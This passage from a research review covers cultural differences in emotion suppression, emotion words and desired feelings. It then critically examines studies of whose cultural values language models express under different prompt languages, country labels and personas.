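Individualism did not predict these gaps. Japanese and American respondents held back negative emotions about equally, with gaps of −0.57 and −0.55. They differed more on positive emotions, where the gap was −0.43 in Japan and −0.07 in the United States. The larger gap in Japan fits the finding that Hmong Americans smile less at happy memories. The gap for positive emotions also varied within East Asia. It was −0.67 in mainland China, the largest anywhere, but almost zero in Hong Kong.

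A country's level of development was a better predictor of how much people held back negative emotions. They did so more in countries with more trust, better government and a higher score on the United Nations' index of income, education and life expectancy. Each of these measures explained about a quarter of the differences between countries. In a larger sample of 19,690 people in 65 nations, each explained 14 to 22%.

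Yeung and colleagues suggest that anger and sadness call attention to problems, and that people need this signal less where institutions work. Someone mistreated by an official can file a complaint instead of shouting. This explanation is plausible but untested, since rich, trusting countries differ from others in many ways. In addition, most respondents in the first sample were students.

The ISEAR reanalysis gives another reason to doubt that collectivism makes people hide their emotions. Its clearest cultural pattern was for long-term orientation, Hofstede's dimension for how far a society encourages people to delay gratification. People in countries that scored high on it reported expressing their emotions less and having fewer bodily sensations. They also reported somewhat weaker emotions and less effort to control them, so they may have had less emotion to express.

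Suppressing emotions may not have the same consequences in every culture. Tsai reports research by José Soto and colleagues in which European Americans who suppressed their emotions more were more depressed and less satisfied with their lives. Among Hong Kong Chinese, suppression was unrelated to depression or life satisfaction.

### Words for emotions

Photograph tests and surveys both depend on translated emotion words, so it matters whether the translations mean the same thing. *Emotion semantics show both cultural variation and universal structure* (Jackson et al., 2019) studied this in 2,474 spoken languages by looking at colexification, where a language has one word for two related concepts. Russian, for example, uses *ruka* for both the hand and the arm. If one group of languages often used a single word for grief and regret, and another often used a single word for grief and anxiety,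 the word for grief would probably mean something somewhat different in each.

Jackson and colleagues turned these shared words into networks that link two emotion concepts if languages name them with the same word. The networks differed significantly between language families, and families that were geographically closer had more similar networks. This is what one would expect if contact between cultures shapes the meanings of emotion words, since neighbouring peoples trade, marry and borrow words.

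In every language family, however, the networks separated emotions mainly by valence (pleasantness) and arousal. A single word is therefore more likely to cover two emotions that are similar in both respects than to cover, say, serenity and terror. But these two scales barely separate anger from fear. Languages seem to share the broad distinctions between emotions but differ in the finer ones, which often determine what a person does.

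Vocabulary is an imperfect guide to feeling. English speakers use "love" for both their children and ice cream, but they can tell the two feelings apart. The results are better evidence of what words mean than of what people experience. They are still a serious problem for anyone who translates "anger" with a dictionary and assumes that respondents in two countries have answered the same question.

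### The feelings people want

In 2006, Tsai, Brian Knutson and Helene Fung proposed affect valuation theory, which distinguishes the feelings people would like to have (ideal affect) from the feelings they do have (actual affect). According to the theory, culture shapes ideal affect more than actual affect, temperament shapes actual affect more than ideal affect, and people often act in ways that bring about the feelings they want.

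The theory's predictions about particular feelings build on Markus and Kitayama's work. Influencing other people requires action, and excitement helps people act. Adjusting to others requires pausing to pay attention to them, which is easier when calm. The theory therefore predicts that European Americans want excitement more than East Asians do, and want calm less. To test this, Tsai and her colleagues asked people to rate, from 1 (never) to 5 (all the time), how often they felt each of a list of states and then how often they would ideally like to feel it. Both predictions held when they compared European Americans with Hong Kong Chinese in 2006.

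A much larger analysis supports only one of them. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Cultural Variation in Affect Valuation* (Tsai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) combined the individual answers of 31,034 people from 124 datasets that many research teams collected between 2002 and 2023. Some of the data came from 18 unpublished reports, which reduces the risk that striking results are overrepresented. The main comparisons involved 10,538 European Americans, 1,939 East Asian Americans and 8,321 East Asians from China, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea.

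Cultures differ in whether people tend to choose the middle or the ends of a rating scale. To correct for this, Tsai and colleagues rescaled each person's answers around that person's own average. They also adjusted ideal affect for actual affect, and vice versa. The table shows the resulting effect sizes, which are the differences between the European American and East Asian averages divided by the standard deviation among individuals.

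| Feelings | Who wants them more | Gap in ideal affect | Gap in actual affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excited, enthusiastic, elated | European Americans | 0.32 | 0.08 (not significant) |
| Calm, peaceful, relaxed | European Americans | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Hostile, nervous, fearful | East Asians | 0.22 | 0.04 (not significant) |
| Dull, sleepy, sluggish | East Asians | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| Positive feelings minus negative ones | European Americans | 0.48 | 0.13 |

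European Americans wanted excitement more than East Asians did, and this difference held whichever team collected the data, among students and other adults, and in published and unpublished work. East Asian Americans were in between, 0.11 below European Americans and 0.22 above East Asians. These gaps are modest. With an effect size of 0.32, a randomly chosen European American wants excitement more than a randomly chosen East Asian about 59% of the time. For the largest gap in the table, 0.51, the figure is about 64%.

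The result for calm contradicts the theory's original prediction, since European Americans wanted it slightly more than East Asians did. East Asian Americans wanted calm about as much as European Americans and 0.22 points more than East Asians on the five-point scale. Tsai and colleagues think that European Americans have come to want calm more, perhaps because of terrorism, financial crises, political division and social media, or because more of them have tried meditation. European Americans' wish for calm rose over the period, but only by about 0.009 points a year, or less than 0.2 points in two decades. The difference between this trend and those in the other groups narrowly missed significance (p = .053). Alternatively, the small early studies may have been unrepresentative.

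The rescaling may also have contributed. Each person's rescaled answers average zero, so a group that strongly rejects unpleasant feelings has to score higher on other feelings, including calm. But Tsai and colleagues found a similar pattern in the original ratings, so rescaling is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

The groups differed most in how much they wanted to feel dull, sleepy or sluggish. East Asians rejected these states less strongly, but they still did not want them, and both groups rated them well below their personal averages. In earlier research on mixed feelings, Sims, Tsai and colleagues (2015) quote a European American student who said "I hate being sad or frustrated" and a Hong Kong student who said "I want to have both balanced sadness and happiness."

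Attitudes to other people's unhappiness may follow the same pattern. People in more individualist countries, such as Germany and the United States, were on average more motivated to make others feel better, according to *How Culture Shapes the Way We Care for Other People’s Emotions*, BFHU's announcement of research with the psychologist Maya Tamir as senior author. People in countries such as Japan, India and China were less likely to think unpleasant emotions should be eliminated.

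The emotions people want to feel vary widely within East Asia. South Koreans wanted excitement much more than Japanese people did, with an effect size of 0.85, well over twice the gap between European Americans and East Asians as a whole. Chinese and Taiwanese participants were in between, closer to the South Koreans. Tsai and colleagues had predicted that South Koreans would value excitement most, partly because Christianity is more common in South Korea and emphasises excited states more than Buddhism does, but they did not test that explanation directly. A study that used only Japanese participants would exaggerate the contrast between East Asia and the United States, and one that used only South Koreans might miss it.

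The average gaps between groups favour the theory that culture shapes ideal affect more than actual affect. Across the three pairs of groups, the gaps in excitement and calm averaged 0.18 for ideal affect and 0.06 for actual affect, and the gaps in unpleasant feelings averaged 0.24 and 0.12. One comparison goes the other way. European Americans and East Asian Americans wanted unpleasant feelings to almost the same degree, with gaps of 0.01 and 0.04, but differed more in how often they felt them, with gaps of 0.16 and 0.15.

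Answers about ideal affect, or how people would like to feel, may partly reflect what their society approves of. If so, the answers would vary more between cultures than people's private wishes do. Also, only five of the sixteen scales met the strictest statistical test for comparing group averages.

Stated preferences do not always match behaviour. In economic games where participants could share money, East Asians favoured partners who looked calm. European Americans gave equally to calm and excited partners, although they reported wanting calm more than excitement. The evidence also comes from a small part of the world. More than half of all participants were in the United States, and the only African data came from 208 people in Ghana.

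### How values connect to emotions

A person's values influence how strongly an event affects them. Conte, Hahnel and Brosch (2023), in *From values to emotions*, tested this with biospheric values, which concern the welfare of nature and belong to universalism in Schwartz's system. In three experiments, participants saw or read positive and negative material about nature and climate change. Those who cared more about nature reported stronger emotions. In the first experiment, they also showed larger responses on a measure of tiny changes in sweating, a sign of arousal.

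The other two experiments examined why. Conte and colleagues distinguished appraisals of how much an event matters to one's goals from appraisals of how well one can cope with it. The first kind linked values to emotions. Someone who cares about nature sees a polluted beach as a threat to something important, and so feels stronger emotions. If societies rank values differently, the same event should provoke stronger feelings in some than in others. But this is an inference from differences between individuals, because the experiments did not compare cultures.

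Values may also influence which emotions people want. Tamir, Schwartz and colleagues (2016), in *Desired emotions across cultures*, proposed that people want emotions that fit their values. They surveyed 2,328 people in eight samples from different cultural regions of the world and found a link for each of Schwartz's four broad groups of values:

- People who endorsed self-transcendence, which includes benevolence, wanted to feel more empathy and compassion.
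- People who endorsed self-enhancement, which includes power, wanted more anger and pride.
- People who endorsed openness to change, which includes self-direction, wanted more interest and excitement.
- People who endorsed conservation, which includes tradition, wanted more calm and less fear.

The link between power and anger shows that people can want to feel unpleasant emotions. Anger is unpleasant, but it can help someone who wants to dominate others. The results also didn't depend on which emotions people already felt, so they can't be explained by ambitious people being angrier and having grown used to it.

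Tamir and colleagues found these links across their cultural samples, so societies may differ in their value priorities but share the connection between values and desired emotions. Suppose people in one country value conservation more than people in another, and in both countries those who value it most also want calm the most. People in the first country may then want calm more on average. This could explain some of the differences in ideal affect, but a link among individuals does not guarantee the same link among country averages, because countries also differ in religion, wealth and much else.

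It is also unclear whether values influence emotions or the reverse. In a preliminary study of 200 people, Tamir and colleagues found initial evidence that values can affect which emotions people want. The eight cultural samples provide only correlations, so a third factor, such as upbringing, might shape both values and desired emotions. None of this research shows that an emotion can change a value. A person who cares about power may want to be angry, but making someone angry may not make them care more about power. Testing that requires an experiment that induces an emotion and then measures the person's values or judgements.

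## Whose values do models express, and what does English-only testing miss?

To tell whether an emotion changes the values a model expresses, researchers first need to know which values it expresses when no emotion is introduced. They usually compare the model's answers with those of a population. A model can misrepresent a population because its typical answer may be far from the population's, or because its answers may vary much less than people's do.

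Suppose half the people in a country rate divorce 1 out of 10 (never justifiable) and the other half rate it 10 (always justifiable). The average is 5.5. A model that plays a thousand people from this country and always answers 5 or 6 gets the average right, but nobody in the country would give either answer. Most studies have looked only at averages.

### Placing models on the cultural map

Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) made the best-known comparison of models' values with those of different countries in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, and later extended it to newer models. They asked five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, the ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map and placed the answers among those of 107 countries and territories. Every prompt was in English and told the model to answer as "an average human being" or a similar persona.

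All five models were on the self-expression side of the map, nearest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o was closest to Finland, at a distance of 0.20, and furthest from Jordan, at 4.10. Finland has fewer than six million people and is unlikely to represent the average person worldwide.

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the test in English with twelve models. Two could not be placed on the map because Llama 3.1 refused to answer questions about homosexuality and abortion, and AceGPT, a model with extra training on Arabic text, refused to answer about national pride. The other ten, including four from Chinese developers, were all on the self-expression side.

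The exact positions are much less reliable than this general lean. Nguyen and Ahmad asked each question in 30 wordings, which differed in tone and in how they described the respondent. They also repeated one wording ten times to measure random variation. They then compared this noise with the differences between models:

noise-to-signal ratio = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

σ_seed is the standard deviation of a model's answers over repeated runs, σ_prompt is the standard deviation over wordings, and σ_culture is the standard deviation between the models' average answers. The ratio exceeded 1 for 49 of the 117 combinations of model and question that had enough answers. In those cases, a single run of the test cannot reliably tell the model apart from the others. A change of tone moved one model, Mistral-7B, by 2.41 on the map, about the same as GPT-4o's average distance from a country in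 the earlier study.

σ_culture compares the models only with one another, so a high ratio does not undermine the lean they share. The friendly and combative tones even pushed the models further towards self-expression on average.

The choice of questionnaire can matter more than the wording. Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, gave eight models a questionnaire based on Hofstede's six dimensions and added up each model's distance from each of six countries across those dimensions. Five models were closest to the United States, but GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 were closest to Iran. The two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were furthest from China, by more than 40 points per dimension on average.

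On Tao and colleagues' map, GPT-4's nearest neighbour was Australia. Luther and Brown did not include Australia, but they found GPT-4 fairly close to all of their six countries except the United States. The two studies used questionnaires that cover different topics. Luther and Brown used Hofstede's, which asks a good deal about bosses, job security and free time. His formulas also contain a constant for each dimension, which Luther and Brown set so that the middle of the scores fell at 50. Different constants would have moved every model relative to every country.

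### Naming a country

Telling a model which country to represent can bring its answers closer to that country's values, though not for every country. Tao and colleagues asked each model to answer as an average person born and living in a given country. GPT-4o's average distance from the countries' actual values fell from 2.42 to 1.57, and its answers moved closer for 71% of countries. The figure was 78% for GPT-4 and 81% for GPT-4-turbo. For Jordan, GPT-4o's distance fell from 4.10 to 0.36, but for Finland, which its default answers already resembled, it rose from 0.20 to 2.43.

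Similarly, when Luther and Brown asked eight models for French answers, all eight gave answers closer to American scores than to French ones.

These prompts test how well a model can imitate someone, but people who ask a chatbot for help rarely ask it to answer as someone from their country. At most they mention where they live. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) compared these situations on 101 WVS questions in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*. They put the questions to each model in local languages and either said that the user came from a country, asked the model to answer as a person from there, or asked it to predict such a person's answer. They measured the distance between the model's answers and the country's real answers on a scale from 0 to 1. The table compares the results with those from an English prompt that named no country.

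| Model | English, no country | User's country stated | Model plays a local person | Model predicts a local person's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.29 |

Stating the user's country made little difference, especially for GPT-5.4. Its answers were much closer to those of people in that country when it was asked to predict what they would say.

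No model could reach a distance of zero on this measure, because Wedgwood and colleagues compared a model's single answer with the answers of a whole population. If 62% of a country says yes and 38% says no, a model that says yes is still 0.38 away from that country. The changes between columns are therefore more informative than the distances themselves.

### An audit of advice in ten countries

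A model's survey answers may also differ from its advice. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested advice with ten personal dilemmas, each ending in "What should I do?" In one, a student hates the degree that their parents chose and borrowed money to pay for. In another, the eldest child of ageing parents has a job offer abroad. Others concern an arranged marriage, a husband who expects his wife to give up her career, and a manager who is making a mistake.

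Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash advised users from ten countries. The audit's summary counts seven languages, though its results list nine. There were four combinations of prompt language and country label:

- English without a label, which served as the baseline and which Jeripity Venkata ran only for the United States
- the country's main language without a label
- the country's main language with a label, such as "I am from India"
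- English with a label

This produced 840 answers. Two other models, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, rated each answer from 1 (strongly collectivist, or putting the family or group first) to 5 (strongly individualist). Jeripity Venkata averaged the two ratings and subtracted the country's average answer to a related WVS question, rescaled to 1 to 5. A positive difference is meant to show that the advice was more individualist than the country's values.

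The gap averaged +0.76 and was +0.92 for GPT-5.4, +0.89 for Claude and +0.46 for Gemini. Jeripity Venkata reported the largest gaps for Nigeria (+1.85) and India (+0.82). Only Japan had a negative gap (−0.43), which Jeripity Venkata attributed to an outdated stereotype of the Japanese as group-minded.

The table shows scores averaged across all three models. The gaps for Nigeria, India and Japan are as reported in the audit, and the others are calculated from its published averages.

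| Country | Survey benchmark | Main language, no label | Main language, label | English, label | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 2.05 | 4.17 | 3.77 | 3.78 | +1.85 |
| Russia | 2.76 | 4.02 | 4.00 | 3.85 | +1.19 |
| China | 2.50 | 3.95 | 3.50 | 3.50 | +1.16 |
| Brazil | 3.24 | 4.10 | 4.27 | 4.02 | +0.89 |
| India | 2.22 | 3.15 | 2.93 | 3.05 | +0.82 |
| Germany | 3.51 | 4.10 | 4.15 | 4.40 | +0.70 |
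| United States | 3.58 | 4.23 | not tested | not tested | +0.65 |
| South Korea | 3.34 | 3.98 | 3.87 | 3.77 | +0.54 |
| Mexico | 3.52 | 4.05 | 3.52 | 3.50 | +0.17 |
| Japan | 4.11 | 3.90 | 3.63 | 3.50 | −0.43 |

Russia, China and Brazil all had larger gaps than India, so the audit's summary is wrong on that point.

### Why the gap is hard to interpret

The gap is the judges' rating minus the benchmark score, but the two scales have no shared zero point. Judges give a 3 to balanced advice, whereas a 3 on the benchmark is a middling survey answer, for instance on how important religion is in one's life. If the judges tended to rate ordinary advice at 3.7, every country would have a gap of about +0.7 even if the models had no cultural lean.

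The American result suggests that something like this happened. If the models expressed American values, their gap for the United States should be near zero, but it was +0.65, only slightly below the +0.77 average for the other nine countries. Either the advice is much more individualist than Americans are, or the scales aren't comparable, and the audit can't show which.

A more basic problem with the benchmarks is that each dilemma rests on a single survey question, and most of those questions are the wrong ones. The audit uses five questions from the World Values Survey, which it identifies by number and topic, but only one of the five numbers matches its stated topic in the survey's own questionnaire.

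| Question number | Topic according to the audit | What the survey asks |
|---|---|---|
| Q6 | Religion | How important religion is in one's life |
| Q31 | Obedience | Whether men make better business executives than women |
| Q45 | Divorce | Whether greater respect for authority would be a good thing |
| Q71 | Authority | How much confidence one has in the government |
| Q75 | Gender roles | How much confidence one has in universities |

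The audit seems to have used the wrong data, rather than mislabelling the right data. Its benchmark for obedience is 4.27 in Mexico and 1.61 in Nigeria, near opposite ends of the scale. In King's College London's comparison of WVS answers, however, Mexicans and Nigerians were almost equally likely to call obedience an important quality in children. The audit appears to have compared advice about a wife's career with people's confidence in universities, and advice about arranged marriage with their views on authority. Jeripity Venkata asked GPT-4o to match the dilemmas to the five topics independently, and it mostly agreed, but this could not show whether the question numbers belonged to those topics.

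The rescaling is another problem. Jeripity Venkata explains a benchmark of 1.00 or 5.00 as a national average at the end of the answer scale, which would require everyone in the country to give the same extreme answer. Mexico's 5.00 on Q71, for example, would mean that no Mexican has any confidence in the government. More likely, 1.00 and 5.00 are the lowest and highest averages in some set of countries.

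Japan has a benchmark of 5.00 on four of the ten dilemmas. No advice can score above 5, so the gap on those four could only be zero or negative. Two of the four are the marriage dilemmas, whose benchmark comes from the question about respect for authority. The Japanese view of respect for authority is unusually negative. IHSN's catalogue entry *World Values Survey 2010, Wave 6* (2021) reports a 2010 average of 2.73 on a scale from 1 (a good thing) to 3 (a bad thing). In the United States, 55% called it a good thing and 12% a bad thing in 2017, according to IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2024). The Japanese gap stayed negative when Jeripity Venkata left out the marriage and gender dilemmas, but two of the remaining seven also had a benchmark of 5.00, and most of the others used the mislabelled questions. The negative gap is therefore poor evidence of a stereotype. Nigeria has the reverse problem,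 because four of its benchmarks are between 1.00 and 1.09, which leaves almost no room for a negative gap.

The judges are another source of error. Their ratings correlated at only 0.575. Averaging two such ratings gives an estimated reliability of about 0.73, which is tolerable for comparing large groups of answers. But even judges whose ratings correlate could both rate every answer a point too high. The judges are also language models, so they may share the lean they were supposed to detect.

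### Comparisons that avoid the benchmark

Some of the audit's findings don't depend on the benchmark. If the same country's advice scores 3.77 under one condition and 4.17 under another, subtracting the benchmark of 2.05 from both leaves the difference unchanged. The objections to the benchmark therefore don't apply to comparisons between conditions within a country or between models that answered the same prompts, but they do apply to comparisons between countries or topics.

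Gemini's advice scored a little over 0.4 points lower on individualism than Claude's or GPT-5.4's. With the language held constant, adding a country label lowered the average score across nine countries from 3.94 to 3.74, making the advice somewhat more group-oriented. The score fell by 0.53 points for Mexico and 0.45 for China, hardly changed for Russia and Germany, and rose by 0.17 for Brazil.

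The effects of language were smaller. With the label held constant, using the country's main language instead of English lowered Claude's scores by 0.14 (p = 0.017) and raised Gemini's by 0.14 (p = 0.034). Neither result is significant after the usual correction for testing three models, which requires a p-value below 0.0167, though Claude's is very close. GPT-5.4's scores rose by 0.09, which the audit reports as no effect, though the rise is close to Gemini's. The opposite effects in Claude and Gemini are worth testing again with better translations, since the audit used Google Translate.

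If the effects are real, averaging across models would hide them. With a label, the average score was 3.74 in the countries' main languages and 3.71 in English, so anyone looking only at these averages would conclude that language made no difference.

### English prompts and Western users

Almost all the studies that placed models on the cultural map used English prompts, although the people surveyed for the map mostly answered in their own languages. English-only studies can't show whether a model leans Western in general or only when prompted in English.

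In the audit, advice given without a label scored 3.15 in Hindi and 4.23 in English for the same dilemmas. An English-only test without labels would miss this difference and give Indians and Americans the same result, because nothing in the prompt shows that the user is Indian. Part of the difference may come from the translation, or from the judges, who knew which country each answer was for. But adding the label in English lowered the score to 3.05, so mentioning India seems to have much the same effect as writing in Hindi.

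Testing only in English and testing only with Western users in mind are separate problems. Nigeria had the largest reported gap even though all its prompts were in English. Translating the prompts into German and Japanese would not have revealed a problem with advice to Nigerians. A researcher who works only in English can still include users from Nigeria, Kenya or India.

The size of the Nigerian gap is weak evidence about the models. The unlabelled prompts for Nigeria and the United States were identical, and the answers scored almost the same, at 4.17 and 4.23. The gaps differed so much because the benchmark was 2.05 for Nigeria and 3.58 for the United States. The effect of the label is better evidence. Adding to the prompt that the user was from Nigeria lowered the score from 4.17 to 3.78 without any change of language. A test that never mentions a country would not detect that change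 in any language.

### Answers that vary too little

The audit collected one answer to each prompt from each model, so it can't show whether the models reflect the variety of views within a country. Most variation in values is among people in the same country.

*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) compared how much models' and people's answers vary by dividing the standard deviation of a model's answers by that of people's. A ratio of 1 means the model's answers vary as much as people's. Each prompt described a real World Values Survey respondent in about 60 words, including age, religion and position on the two axes of the cultural map, and asked how this person would answer. The ratio was 0.58 for GPT-4o, 0.60 for Claude Opus 4, 0.65 for GPT-5.4-mini and 0.87 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-4o matched the respondent's exact answer 52.8% of the time, hardly better than always choosing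 the most common answer to each question (52.6%).

Some loss of variety is reasonable. A sixty-word description can't determine what someone thinks, so two people with the same description may disagree, while a model that makes its best guess will answer the same for both. Ziaei estimates that even the best possible guesser would have a ratio of only about 0.31. A low ratio is therefore a serious fault if the answers are meant to replace a survey, but less so if they are meant to predict individuals.

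Training seems to cause much of the loss. Ziaei measured one model, Llama 3.1 70B, at successive stages of training. Before fine-tuning, its ratio was 1.22, with no difference between Western and other countries. After the first stage of fine-tuning, the ratio was 0.81 for five Western countries and 0.43 for seven others. Further tuning on WVS answers made the model the most accurate in the study, but the ratio for Nigeria fell to 0.11, compared with 0.70 to 0.87 for the Western countries. Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya were all below 0.31, so the model missed differences that it could have predicted even from the short descriptions. All the prompts were in English.

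The clearest case was a question about whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). The tuned model answered 1 for all 1,544 respondents. Kenyans averaged 3.44, and their answers varied widely. A researcher who used the model's answers in place of a survey would conclude that nobody in Kenya thinks wife-beating is ever justifiable. Whether a model that gives advice should reflect such views is a separate question.

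Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, found a similar pattern in six smaller open models. They measured how much simulated people from different countries disagreed, on a scale where 0 means identical answers. Real people scored 37.9, and the models scored between 17.5 and 31.2. Tuning on survey data brought the models' answers closer to those of the people they were simulating, but lowered the disagreement score below 11 in every case.

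In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) tried to restore the variety without retraining the models. They took real respondents' answers to the questions behind the cultural map and turned them into short descriptions of what each person values. Twelve models then answered other WVS questions as these people, and the researchers averaged the results for each of ten countries. For most combinations of model and country, these value-based personas predicted the national average better than a country label or a description by age, education and similar traits. Predictions improved most for countries such as Ghana that appear less often in training data. Adding a nationality to the value descriptions helped only a little.

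The answers were still much less diverse than people's, so Abels and colleagues adjusted the probabilities that a model assigns to each answer. If pₖ is the probability of answer k and rₖ is its number on the scale, the adjusted probability is

qₖ ∝ pₖ^(1/T) · exp(β rₖ)

Setting T above 1 flattens the distribution, which usually pulls the average towards the middle of the scale. β then tilts the distribution until the average returns to where it was. Suppose a model gives answers 1 to 4 probabilities of 70%, 28%, 1.9% and 0.1%, for an average of 1.32. With T = 3, flattening changes these to about 47%, 34%, 14% and 5%, and the average rises to 1.78. The tilt then gives 73%, 23%, 4% and 0.6%. The average is 1.32 again, but the variance is about a quarter larger than it was originally, because the two rarest answers have become more likely.

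Abels and colleagues chose T for each question by comparing the models' answers with people's answers on all the other questions. The adjusted answers were about as diverse as human ones. But the method needs survey data from the same population, both to write the personas and to set T, so it can't make the models' answers more diverse for a country nobody has surveyed.

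## Does asking in another language bring out the values of its speakers?

People who use a chatbot in Arabic might expect its answers to reflect the values of Arabic speakers. For that to happen, the answers must change with the prompt language and move closer to those values. Its answers in Arabic could differ from those in English and still be no closer to what Arabic speakers think, or even be further away.

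Wedgwood and colleagues, who compared country labels, personas and predictions, measured change and direction separately. Let B be a model's answer in English, R its answer to the translated question, and H the answers of people whom the WVS interviewed in that language. With d as a distance between 0 and 1,

shift = d(R, B)

gain = d(B, H) − d(R, H)

The shift is how far the answer moved in any direction. The gain is positive if the answer moved closer to people's answers and negative if it moved away. The gain cannot be larger than the shift, and equals it only if every answer moves straight towards the human ones. The table gives averages for two kinds of translated questions: those that named no country, and those that asked the model to predict how someone from a particular country would answer.

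| Model | Shift, translation only | Gain, translation only | Shift, prediction | Gain, prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.137 | −0.005 | 0.261 | +0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.105 | −0.010 | 0.209 | +0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.128 | +0.012 | 0.238 | +0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.128 | −0.034 | 0.255 | +0.034 |

Changing only the language of the prompts moved the models' answers by more than a tenth of the scale, but three of the four models were slightly further from the speakers' answers than in English. Gemini moved closer, but by less than a tenth of the amount its answers shifted. Some of the shift may be random, because Wedgwood and colleagues collected only one answer to each prompt.

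Three models built for particular languages, Jais (Arabic), YandexGPT (Russian) and Airavata (Hindi), predicted local answers less accurately than GPT-5.4 and Gemini did in the same languages. On average, Jais's predictions for Egypt, Jordan and Morocco were further from the real answers than its ordinary English answers were. But Jais and YandexGPT are small models, so their size may explain the result better than their training languages do.

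### GlobalOpinionQA and other early tests

*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) also found that changing the language of a question can change a model's answers without bringing them closer to the views of that language's speakers. The researchers tested one model from Anthropic, where they worked, on GlobalOpinionQA, a dataset they built from 2,556 multiple-choice survey questions. Of these, 353 came from the WVS and the rest from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation.

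Instead of taking a single answer, they recorded the probability that the model assigned to each option. They then compared these probabilities with the shares of people in each country who chose each option. Their measure of similarity, averaged over n questions, was

S = (1/n) Σ [1 − JSD(P_model, P_country)]

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when two sets of proportions are identical and 1 when they have no answer in common.

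When asked in English, the model gave answers most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Durmus and colleagues then used a language model to translate the questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish, and native speakers checked the translations. Asking in these languages did not make the model's answers most similar to those of the people who speak them. When asked in Russian, the model still answered more like people in the United States, Canada and some European countries than like people in Russia.

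Naming a country in an English prompt worked better overall, but it could exaggerate that country's views. About 31% of both Americans and Russians said that sex between unmarried adults was morally unacceptable. By default, the model gave this option a probability of 0.8%, far too low for either country. When asked how someone from Russia would answer, it raised the probability to 73.9% and gave "morally acceptable" only 0.5%, though 42.1% of Russians chose it.

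This model's lean is not surprising, since most of its training text was English and most of the people who rated its answers were North American. But earlier models trained on many languages had a similar problem, according to a review, *LLMs and Cultural Values* (Rigouts Terryn and Bulté, 2025). Arora and colleagues had three such models fill in missing words in survey statements in 13 languages. The models' answers differed between languages, but the differences did not match those that surveys had found between the corresponding countries. *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs* (Zhong, Yun and Sun, 2024) also found that a model could express different values when asked the same question in Chinese and English, though its answers within each language were fairly consistent.

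AlKhamissi and colleagues compared models' answers with World Values Survey responses from Egypt and the United States, and found a closer match when the prompt was in the country's main language. But the prompts also described a persona with details such as social class and region, so language was not the only clue to the respondent's culture.

### Naming a culture compared with using its language

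Rigouts Terryn and Bulté compared the two approaches on a much larger scale. They gave ten models 63 questions from the WVS and Hofstede's survey in 11 languages, and first-language speakers corrected the translations. Each question had four versions, some with an instruction to answer from a particular cultural perspective and some without. The study produced 332,640 answers.

Switching the language and naming a culture both changed the models' answers. Naming a culture brought the answers closer to that culture's survey results than switching to its language did, and doing both was no better than naming the culture in English. In every case, the models still leaned towards the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. Wherever their developers were based, the models gave fairly neutral answers on most topics and progressive ones on a few, such as social tolerance.

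Luther and Brown (2025), in *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, found similar results for China. They gave Hofstede's questionnaire to four OpenAI models and two DeepSeek models, and collected 20 completed surveys for each combination of model and prompt. The table shows how far, on average, the models were from China's scores, in points per dimension, calculated from the published totals.

| Prompt | Average distance from China |
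|---|---|
| English, no country | 37.5 |
| Chinese, no country | 31.8 |
| Chinese, told to answer as a person in China | 29.4 |
| English, told to answer as a person in China | 26.3 |

Switching the prompt to Chinese reduced the distance between the models' answers and China's by 15%, while naming China in an English prompt reduced it by 30%. When prompted in Chinese with no country named, the models were still closer on average to the United States, at 24.1 points, than to China. The models also differed widely. GPT-4.1 came within 15 points of China when prompted in Chinese, while both DeepSeek models stayed closer to the United States under every prompt.

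One possible reason English prompts work better for representing China is that models learn much of what they know about other cultures from English text. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté take this explanation from research by Kharchenko and colleagues. English text often describes other cultures from the outside. A model could learn from it that Russians are conservative about sex without learning how much Russians disagree with one another, which would fit the overshoot in GlobalOpinionQA.

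### Matches that come from moderate answers

A model can also match a country by accident. In *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025) asked ten models to play an average person from each of 20 countries, in each of 20 languages. The answers to Hofstede's questionnaire clustered near the middle of the scale for every country. The models' scores came closest to the real ones for India, but India's real scores are also close to the average of the 20 countries. A model that gave the same middling answers for every country would therefore match India's scores well.

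To allow for this, Sukiennik and colleagues divided each country's distance from the 20-country average by the models' distance from that country. A high ratio means the models came close to a country with unusual scores. The United States had the highest ratio, at 1.99, followed by Germany at 1.13. India's was 1.02, and Bangladesh's was the lowest at 0.59.

The effect of language depended on where the models came from. American models matched the United States better in English and China better in Chinese, as one would expect if a language brought out its speakers' values. Chinese models did the opposite. The models are now old (the newest American one was GPT-4o), but these opposite effects show why an average across models can mislead.

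In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) asked six Google and OpenAI models, in Danish, Dutch, English or Portuguese, to imagine surveying ten random people about a topic and to write down the responses. The prompts avoided country names and direct questions. Another model labelled each response as for or against. The researchers then compared the share in favour on each topic with the share in real surveys.

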